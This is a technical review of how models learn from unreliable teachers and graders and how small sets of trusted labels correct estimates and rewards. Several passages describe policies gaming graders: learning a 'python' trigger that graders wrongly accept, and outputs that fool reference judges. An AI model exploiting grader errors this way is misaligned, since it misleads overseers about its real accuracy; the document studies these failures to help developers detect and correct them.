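*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows exactly how much of its teacher's error a student corrects when it learns a linear function of fixed features. In the simplest case, the student inherits all of the error that its features can represent and filters out the rest. Suppose two teachers each have a mean squared error of 5, and the student's features can represent 4 of the first teacher's error and 1 of the second's. If the features can also represent the truth, the student's error will be 4 with the first teacher and 1 with the second, so the teachers' accuracy alone doesn't determine which is better to learn from.

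Unlabelled data alone can't show whether learning from a teacher will reduce a student's error. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same inputs, teachers and students but different true answers, so only information about those answers can distinguish them. Learning from one of the teachers lowers the squared error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other.

Pretraining can supply some of this information. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a simplified student that starts fairly close to the truth because of pretraining. If d is its distance from the truth, the average pull of training towards the truth is at least

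μd − φ

where μ describes the task and φ limits the bias in the teacher's labels. The student is sure to keep improving, on average, only while d is greater than φ/μ. Random errors average out of φ, but systematic ones don't. In tests on hundreds of checkpoints from two families of language models, students began to outperform their teachers only after enough pretraining.

Too much training on the teacher's labels can stop a student from correcting the teacher's errors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a student that knows hard, general skills from pretraining and learns easier, specialised ones from its teacher, but can forget the hard skills if trained too much. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) similarly finds that with abundant data a student corrects labels early in training but can get worse later. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism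 for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that having too few examples to copy the teacher exactly can help a student outperform a teacher with the same capacity and training rule.

Pretraining is less useful if it gives teacher and student the same misconceptions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 student–teacher pairs on 15 datasets and found that students gained more when their mistakes differed from their teachers'. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They did not isolate the cause of this similarity, but models that learn from much the same text could plausibly acquire the same errors. A student's prior knowledge would then support the teacher's wrong label.

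A student may also fail to correct its teacher's errors when the two models' training data differ. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of a model that relies on the background to tell cows from camels, because cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. In their theory, a student with enough labels always outperforms its teacher if unusual backgrounds are equally common in both models' training data. If the proportions differ, the student may not outperform its teacher even with unlimited labels. In their experiments, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved results.

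A developer who knows about a bias can describe it to the student. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) trained a model to imitate politically slanted writing, with a note on each example stating its slant. When the model was later asked for unbiased writing, a language-model judge rated 64.8% of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without notes. The original model scored 82.0%, so the notes prevented only part of the decline.

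### Optimising preferences or improving the examples

Developers often train a model to imitate example answers, then improve it using comparisons between pairs of answers. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, tested what happens when both the examples and the comparisons are unreliable.

In one study, a small language model learned from correct answers to half of a set of questions, and a larger model then learned from the small model's answers to the other half. Another version of the small model learned to choose the better of two answers. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. On every task, the larger model outperformed the small one after imitating its answers, but did much worse than when it was trained on correct examples.

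The researchers then compared two uses of the small model's choices. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. Iterative label refinement (ILR) uses the choices to edit the examples:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the half it didn't train on.
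3. Ask the unreliable supervisor to choose between each new answer and the existing example.
4. Replace examples where the supervisor prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round.
5. Train a new model on the edited dataset, starting again from the pretrained model.

Splitting the data matters because a model tends to repeat mistakes from questions it trained on. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics when a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one:

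| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO adjusted for noisy preferences (cDPO) | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| DPO comparing new answers with the examples | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

ILR also did better than DPO in the other three settings. The third row suggests that its advantage didn't come from the choice of pairs, because DPO gained little from similar ones. But the supervisor's choices were necessary, since performance fell on every task when the researchers replaced examples with new answers without asking the supervisor.

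Ye and colleagues repeated their comparison of ILR and DPO with people who had only one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison of answers. One person described a random forest, a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and another replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, ILR improved a 70-billion-parameter model more than DPO did. GPT-4o judged the results, so its biases might have influenced them. The study also didn't test methods that train a separate reward model.

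### Why imitation amplifies errors less

Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to a dilemma over how strongly to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. A weak penalty let the model exploit the supervisor's mistakes, while a strong one kept it from changing enough to unlearn errors from the original examples. With perfect comparisons, a weak penalty worked best. ILR moved the model further from its starting point than DPO did and still improved it, so staying close to the starting point can't explain ILR's success.

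A simple calculation shows another difference. Suppose 10% of the examples have a misleading style, and the supervisor prefers it in 60% of comparisons with other answers. A model that imitates the examples uses the style about 10% of the time. At DPO's optimum, the odds of the style are multiplied by

(0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, this factor is about 58, which raises the style's share from 10% to 87%. One round of ILR raises the share only to 11.8%. For 9% of questions, the new answer has the style and the existing example doesn't, and for another 9% the reverse is true. The supervisor's choices add the style to 5.4% of the dataset and remove it from 3.6%.

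The same arithmetic shows when ILR improves accuracy. Let b be the share of questions where the new answer is right and the existing one wrong, and a the share where the reverse is true. If the supervisor chooses the right answer with probability p in both cases, accuracy rises when

bp > a(1 − p)

A supervisor that is right slightly more than half the time is good enough if the new answers are at least as accurate as the old ones. But p is an average, so a supervisor with p = 0.7 may still choose wrongly every time an answer has a particular flaw.

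### Whether repeated rounds bring optimisation back

The small changes from each round of ILR accumulate. With the 60% preference, the misleading style would exceed half of the dataset after 12 rounds. A flaw that the supervisor always prefers spreads much faster. If it starts in 1% of examples and each new model reproduces it as often as it appears in the data, its share nearly doubles each round at first. It reaches 15% after four rounds and 42% after six, even with the 15% limit on replacements.

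Repeated selection is therefore a slower form of optimisation against the supervisor. If a model retrains only on the better of each pair of its own answers, and imitates the chosen answers perfectly, t rounds have the same effect as choosing the best of 2^t answers from the original model. Six rounds match best-of-64 sampling, and the limit on how much errors can grow weakens with each round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves more generally that when a model repeatedly retrains on selected samples of its own output, its expected reward according to whoever selects them rises towards the maximum, and the variation in reward disappears.

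Whether true reward also rises depends on the selection errors. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that the loop can reach the maximum true reward despite some noise and malicious selection. But if the corrupted choices are negatively correlated with the true reward, the loop may oscillate or move away from the maximum.

Retraining from the pretrained model gives ILR some protection against flawed examples, because the new model may correct a flaw instead of reproducing it. This protection is weakest for errors that cover whole neighbourhoods or that pretraining supports. Ye and colleagues tested at most six rounds with simulated supervisors and two with people, so their results don't show what happens over many rounds. People chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, perhaps because the answers were becoming harder to judge or because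 few were still better than the examples.

Keeping some original examples in every round would limit the spread of a flaw. In the loop that retrains on the better of two answers, a flaw that starts in 1% of answers and always wins the comparison would eventually take over. It would instead settle at 10% if original examples made up half of each round's data, and at about 3% if they made up 60%. But keeping original examples would also limit the spread of improvements that start out equally rare.

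## Using a small amount of trusted checking

Keeping original examples in the training data limits a flaw only if those examples don't have the same flaw, and checking this requires trusted labels. Trusted labels are expensive, so developers need to know how few are enough. A few hundred can be enough to measure a policy's accuracy, even if the grader's errors are systematic, but training an accurate policy with such a grader can require many more.

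### Correcting the acceptance rate

A developer who knows a grader's error rates can work out the policy's accuracy without any new labels. The average grader reward is FPR + J × R, so

**accuracy = (acceptance rate − FPR) / J**

Suppose the grader accepts 80% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, so J is 0.7. If it accepts 24% of all outputs, then (0.24 − 0.10)/0.7 = 20% of all outputs are correct. Systematic errors don't bias this average as long as both rates are right. The noise-corrected training methods apply the same algebra to individual rewards, where it fails if errors are systematic.

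The formula fails when the rates drift. Suppose training leaves accuracy at 20% but teaches the policy a trigger that raises the false-positive rate to 27.5%. The grader now accepts 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.275 = 38% of outputs. With the old rates, the formula gives an accuracy of 40%, so the developer would wrongly conclude that accuracy had doubled. Some larger drifts are detectable because they push the acceptance rate above 80%, which would imply that more than 100% of outputs were correct.

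*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both error rates into a statistical estimate and has a version for judges whose error rates differ between groups of outputs. Grouping helps if training only changes how common each group is, but the developer has to know which groups matter. Grouping also fails if the grader accepts every output in a group, such as all outputs containing "python", because J is then zero in that group and the formula would divide by zero. Only trusted labels can show how many of those outputs are correct.

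### Subtracting the grader's average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method that needs no error rates. The grader scores a large sample of N outputs. It also scores a small random sample of n outputs that have trusted labels. If g is the grader reward and r the true reward, the estimate is

**accuracy = (average g over the N outputs) − (average of g − r over the n trusted outputs)**

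For example, suppose the grader accepts 38% of 100,000 outputs. In a trusted sample of 500, it accepts 39%, but only 21% of the 500 are correct. The grader overrates the policy by 18 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 38 − 18 = 20%.

The average of g is the same in both samples, apart from chance, so it cancels and leaves the average of r. The estimate is therefore unbiased whatever mistakes the grader makes. Its variance is

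Var(g)/N + Var(g − r)/n

Automated grading takes little effort, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The second term depends on how much the grader's error varies between outputs, not on its average. If a grader overrated every output by the same amount, a single trusted label would be enough to measure the bias.

With an inconsistent grader, however, the estimate can be less precise than the plain average of the trusted labels, whose variance is Var(r)/n. The remedy is to give the new estimate a weight λ and the plain average a weight 1 − λ. For large N, the best λ is the covariance of g and r divided by the variance of g. The table shows 95% margins of error with 500 trusted labels and an accuracy of 20%:

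| Grader | Trusted labels alone | Subtracting average error | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift (FPR 10%, FNR 20%) | ±3.5 points | ±3.0 points | ±2.6 points |
| After the drift (FPR 27.5%, FNR 20%) | ±3.5 points | ±4.2 points | ±3.2 points |

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on scientific data. It needed 189 labelled images to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 using labels alone. The reduction was much smaller in a study of gene expression, from 900 labels to 764. In every application, treating the model's predictions as true gave a confidence interval that did not contain the right value.

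The method assumes that the developer didn't train the grader on the trusted sample, since that would make its errors smaller there than elsewhere. It also assumes that the trusted outputs are a random sample from the same distribution as the rest, which in training means the current policy. Before the drift, the grader overrated the policy by 4 points. A developer who subtracted those 4 points from the new acceptance rate of 38% would get 34%, when the true accuracy is still 20%. Collecting more labels on outputs from before the drift would only narrow the margin of error around 34%.

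Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to two kinds of shift. In the first, how common each kind of input is changes, but its correct label doesn't. A developer could then reuse old labels by weighting each output by its density ratio. This is valid in principle because changing the policy doesn't change which outputs are correct. But if a trigger was once extremely rare, the old sample will probably contain no examples of it to weight.

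In the second kind of shift, the share of each class changes but the examples within each class look the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this assumption and labels from 2013 to count plankton in images from 2014. The assumption fails when a policy learns a trigger, because the wrong outputs after training differ from those before it, so fresh labels are safer.

A developer who regularly measured accuracy with trusted labels could tell when to stop training. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, accuracy falls from 83% to 73% between times 5 and 10 while grader reward keeps rising. With 500 trusted labels at each point, the margins of error would be under 4 points, so the fall would be clear. Stopping once the fall was detected would preserve most of the accuracy, but measurement alone can't make further training against that grader useful.

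### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the best-weighted estimate can't be improved on. Their theorem covers yes-or-no scores, random samples and methods that are unbiased for every judge. With such a method, each trusted label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. Such a judge can therefore save at most half of the trusted labels, however many outputs it grades.

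To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge makes 10 mistakes. If the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 correct ones, half of its rejections are mistakes. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each trusted label is as useful as 1.8 trusted labels without the judge. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would also make 10 mistakes, but its verdicts would contain no information about which answers are correct. Both judges have a 90% agreement rate, so that rate can't be used to distinguish them.

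In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts saved somewhat more labels, but the factor was still below two for models stronger than the judge.

The limit is much higher when checking is easier than solving. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 20. A checker with a reliable answer key may therefore save many more labels than a language model judging work it could barely do itself.

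The judge's bias also has to be measured again for each model. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. A scores 95 and B scores 90 when graded against the judge's answers, because each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake. The judge could misrank two checkpoints of one training run in the same way.

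Comparing two versions of a model can take fewer labels than measuring either one. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses trusted labels only where the versions disagree. If they agree on 95% of questions, those questions can't affect the difference in accuracy, so at most 5% need labels. A judge can help choose which of these to label, as long as each question keeps some minimum chance of selection and is chosen before its label is known. For example, a developer could label a random half of the questions whose answers the judge flags as suspicious and count each one twice, then label a random twentieth of the others and count each one 20 times. A biased judge would waste labels, but the guarantee would still hold.

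### Putting trusted labels into the reward

The same correction can be applied to the rewards in training. Suppose the training program sends a random share s of outputs to a trusted source. An unchecked output gets the grader reward g, and a checked one gets

g − (g − r)/s

The average over checked and unchecked cases is exactly r for every output, including one with a trigger. If s is 1%, a false positive receives +1 in the 99 cases out of 100 that are unchecked and 1 − 100 = −99 in the one that is checked, which averages zero. With an ordinary policy gradient, even a tiny share of random checks would therefore make the expected update follow the true reward.

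The drawback is variance. A few rewards of −99 would dominate the updates they appeared in, and many updates might contain none. Capping the size of each change, or rescaling rewards within a group as GRPO does, would make training steadier but bring back some of the bias. Very few labels can therefore be enough for a guarantee about the average update, but a reliable training run needs more.

Egashira and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement on their decimal sums, replacing the faulty grader with a correct one at regular intervals. For faults that normally caused a plateau, using the correct grader once every 10 steps was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For the "python" fault, sparse use slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it required the correct grader every second step. At 256 answers per step, 500 steps require 12,800 trusted verdicts on the first schedule and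 64,000 on the second.

With sparse checks, the result was worse than the replicator equation would have predicted. When a correct grader is used on one step in 10, a wrong answer containing "python" earns an average reward of 0.9 and a correct answer earns 1, so correct answers should eventually become dominant. But the equation does not include the spread of habits between questions, and a habit that earns reward on every sum can spread faster than the occasional correctly graded steps can reverse it.

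Even when accuracy recovered, the models usually kept producing the trigger, now combined with correct reasoning, and the faulty grader's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. Once that grader accepted every answer, the advantages on its steps were all zero, so the models learned only from the steps with the correct grader.

The same schedule can be enough for one fault and far too sparse for another, so a developer who doesn't know the fault can't set the schedule in advance. Egashira and colleagues tested only this arithmetic task and schedules that switched to the trusted grader for a whole step. Spreading the same number of trusted verdicts across all steps might work better or worse.

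### Checking the model's own majority answer

Training tends to collapse eventually when a model learns from its own majority answer, because nothing outside the model corrects a common mistake. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds one outside check per question. The model gives eight answers, and a separate system translates the question and the most common answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If the system finds a proof, answers that match the most common one get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.

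If it finds no proof, the majority answer may be wrong, or the translation or the search for a proof may have failed. The method then gives the majority answer a small penalty and favours the more popular of the remaining answers. In the earlier example, the answers were 12, 12, 15, 7, 9, 20, 31 and 44, and the correct one was 15. Majority voting rewards both answers of 12. Under the new rule, an unproved 12 gets −0.0019 and every other answer gets +0.0006. GRPO rescales these tiny rewards to advantages of −1.73 and +0.58. Training then pushes the model away from 12 and towards 15, but just as strongly towards the five other wrong answers.

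The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics, programming and general ability:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reference answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof check, small penalty if unproved | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Proof check, no reward if unproved | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof check, majority rewarded if unproved | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |

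With the full method, the models did about as well as with correct reference answers. But the last row casts doubt on the smaller differences. If the majority answer earns 1 whether or not it has a proof, the rule is just majority voting. Yet the scores in that row are 0.4 to 7.3 points lower than in the majority-vote row. Chen and colleagues attribute this to rewarding an unproved majority, which they say speeds up collapse, but that can't explain a difference between two rules that give the same rewards. Variation between runs or some unstated difference in setup is more likely. Majority-vote training may vary more than the other methods because it is prone to collapse, but gaps of one or two points still need to be interpreted with caution.

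### Choosing which questions to label

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, obtained correct answers for 20% of the training questions and used the model's majority answers for some or all of the rest. To decide which questions are worth labelling, they compare the eight advantages that the majority answer would give with the eight that the correct answer would give. The distance between these two lists measures how much a label would change the update:

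- If the majority answer is right, the distance is 0.
- If none of the eight answers is right, it is 2.8. The label removes a misleading update, but there is no correct answer to reinforce.
- If seven answers share one mistake and the eighth is right, it is 5.7, the maximum. The two updates then point in exactly opposite directions.

This distance can't be calculated before buying the label, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to predict it from features such as how the answers are distributed, their lengths and the model's internal activity. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right. The most reliable majority answers stay in training with a reduced weight. Among the other questions, the second classifier chooses which ones to label, and the method drops the rest. The table shows average scores on six sets of mathematical problems:

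| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, majority answers only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| Random 20%, majority answers for the rest | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| 20% with the largest true distance, majority answers for the rest | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
| 20% chosen by the classifiers, unreliable questions dropped | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| All questions | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

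Random labels made almost no difference, while the full method recovered between 55% and 88% of the gap between no labels and all labels. The choice of questions was only part of the reason. The method in the third row chooses labels using the true distance, which no classifier can beat, but it scores lower than the method in the fourth row because it still trains on wrong majority answers to the other questions. When Wang and colleagues removed all the majority answers and trained only on the random 20%, the models did better than with both, because the harm from the wrong majority answers had outweighed the benefit of the random labels.

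The second classifier's choices also mattered, since replacing them with random ones lowered the scores. In this setting, trusted labels both train the model directly and help identify which untrusted labels to leave out.

### Choosing between explanations of the data

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied the second use mathematically in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017). They assume that a share α of a dataset comes from the distribution of interest and make no assumption about the rest. The honest data can be a minority, in which case no algorithm can always find the right answer, because the bad data can look like an honest dataset with a different answer.

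But in their first framework, list-decodable learning, an algorithm can still return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The length of the list depends on α, not on the size of the dataset. In semi-verified learning, a small trusted sample then helps select the right answer. They prove that this is possible for a broad class of problems in which the honest data are sufficiently regular, such as estimating the average of a distribution with limited spread.

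Suppose a dataset contains 30,000 labelled examples in three equal groups, and each group fits a different yes-or-no rule perfectly. More examples in the same proportions would never show which group is labelled correctly. If each pair of rules disagrees on 20% of inputs, 24 random trusted examples would rule out both wrong rules with at least 99% probability. If each pair disagrees on only 1% of inputs, it would take about 530. But a developer who can choose the examples needs at most two, because each trusted label on an input where the remaining rules disagree eliminates at least one of them.

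The trusted labels supply information that the grader's scores lack. But to choose a label that decides between two explanations, the developer must first think of both or use an algorithm that generates them.

Random checks find a trigger most easily once it is common. In the example with three kinds of answer, the trigger appears in 1% of outputs at the start and 27% at time 10. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such output, a developer needs about 300 random labels at the start but only 10 later. Detection therefore takes the most labels before training has reinforced the trigger, which is when it would be most useful.

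### Escalating uncertain cases

A developer can have a trusted source check only the outputs that the grader has low confidence in, instead of a random sample. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) gives a version of this rule with a guarantee. A language-model judge compares two responses, and its verdict stands if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the comparison goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

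A small set of human-labeled comparisons determines the thresholds. The procedure starts with a strict threshold and lowers it as long as the labels support the target level of agreement. Suppose the target is 90% agreement, and people disagree with the judge on 10 of the 200 comparisons that pass a threshold. With 95% confidence, the true rate of disagreement is below 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. The theorem guarantees that, with a chosen probability, the judges will agree with people on at least the target share of the cases they decide. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding nearly 80% of cases.

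The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Training against the judges breaks this assumption because it changes the policy's outputs. When a judge confidently accepts a wrong output, the system doesn't escalate it and the policy earns full reward, so training favours the errors that the rule misses. A developer would also need to check a random sample of confident verdicts and recalibrate the thresholds on the current policy's outputs.

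Leaving out uncertain cases can also distort a measurement, as Dorner and colleagues point out. Suppose a judge decides 800 of 1,000 cases, and the policy is right on 90% of those but only 30% of the other 200. Counting only the decided cases would put the policy's accuracy at 90%, but its accuracy on all 1,000 is 78%.

Some training systems recheck only rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi describe one, TinyV, which uses a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. This raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. But rechecking rejections can correct only the checker's false negatives, not its false positives. It also adds false positives from the second model, which the study didn't report. To catch exploitable errors, the trusted source has to check outputs that the grader accepts.

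Developers can also retrain a grader on the errors that trusted checks uncover. This reduces the known failures, but the policy can still learn to exploit others.

### When the trusted source is wrong

All these methods assume the trusted labels are correct, but real ones often aren't. Gupta and Joshi report faults in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgments on steps in mathematical solutions. Proof checking can also mislabel answers, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement means the same as the original question. In *JURY-RL*, 15.5% of the answers that passed the proof check were wrong, and the check rejected 12% of correct answers.

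If the trusted source makes mistakes, the estimates converge on the wrong number. Suppose it misjudges 5% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, and the policy is right 20% of the time. Subtracting the grader's average error, as measured against the trusted source, then gives an estimated accuracy of 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 23%, however many labels the developer collects. An error of 3 points may be tolerable, but it could be larger if the policy learns to produce outputs that fool the trusted source.

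Errors that the grader and the trusted source share are the most serious. If both accept a wrong output, the difference between their grades is zero, so the correction leaves the mistake in place. If the correct grader in the alternation experiment had also accepted "python", switching between the two would not have helped. A trusted source should therefore make fewer mistakes than the grader, and different ones. An expert who reads the same persuasive text may share more errors with a language-model judge than a program that tests whether the answer works does.

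Even a weak source can be useful if its mistakes differ from those of the majority vote. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 25 to 39% of the answers an outside tool approved were correct. Giving approved answers extra weight in the majority vote still beat plain majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and test. Using the tool to discard answers made results worse.

The way a developer uses the trusted source also affects how long it stays reliable. Once its verdicts are part of the reward, the policy can learn to exploit its errors as well as the grader's. Even a judge outside the training loop can be exploited this way. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies trained against reasoning models learned to write outputs that also fooled the reference judge, and reached an 89.6% win rate on a benchmark's creative-writing tasks. The source is under much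 less optimization pressure if the developer uses its labels only to measure the policy. Some pressure remains if the developer uses those labels to pick the best of many checkpoints, because that is a mild form of best-of-N selection.
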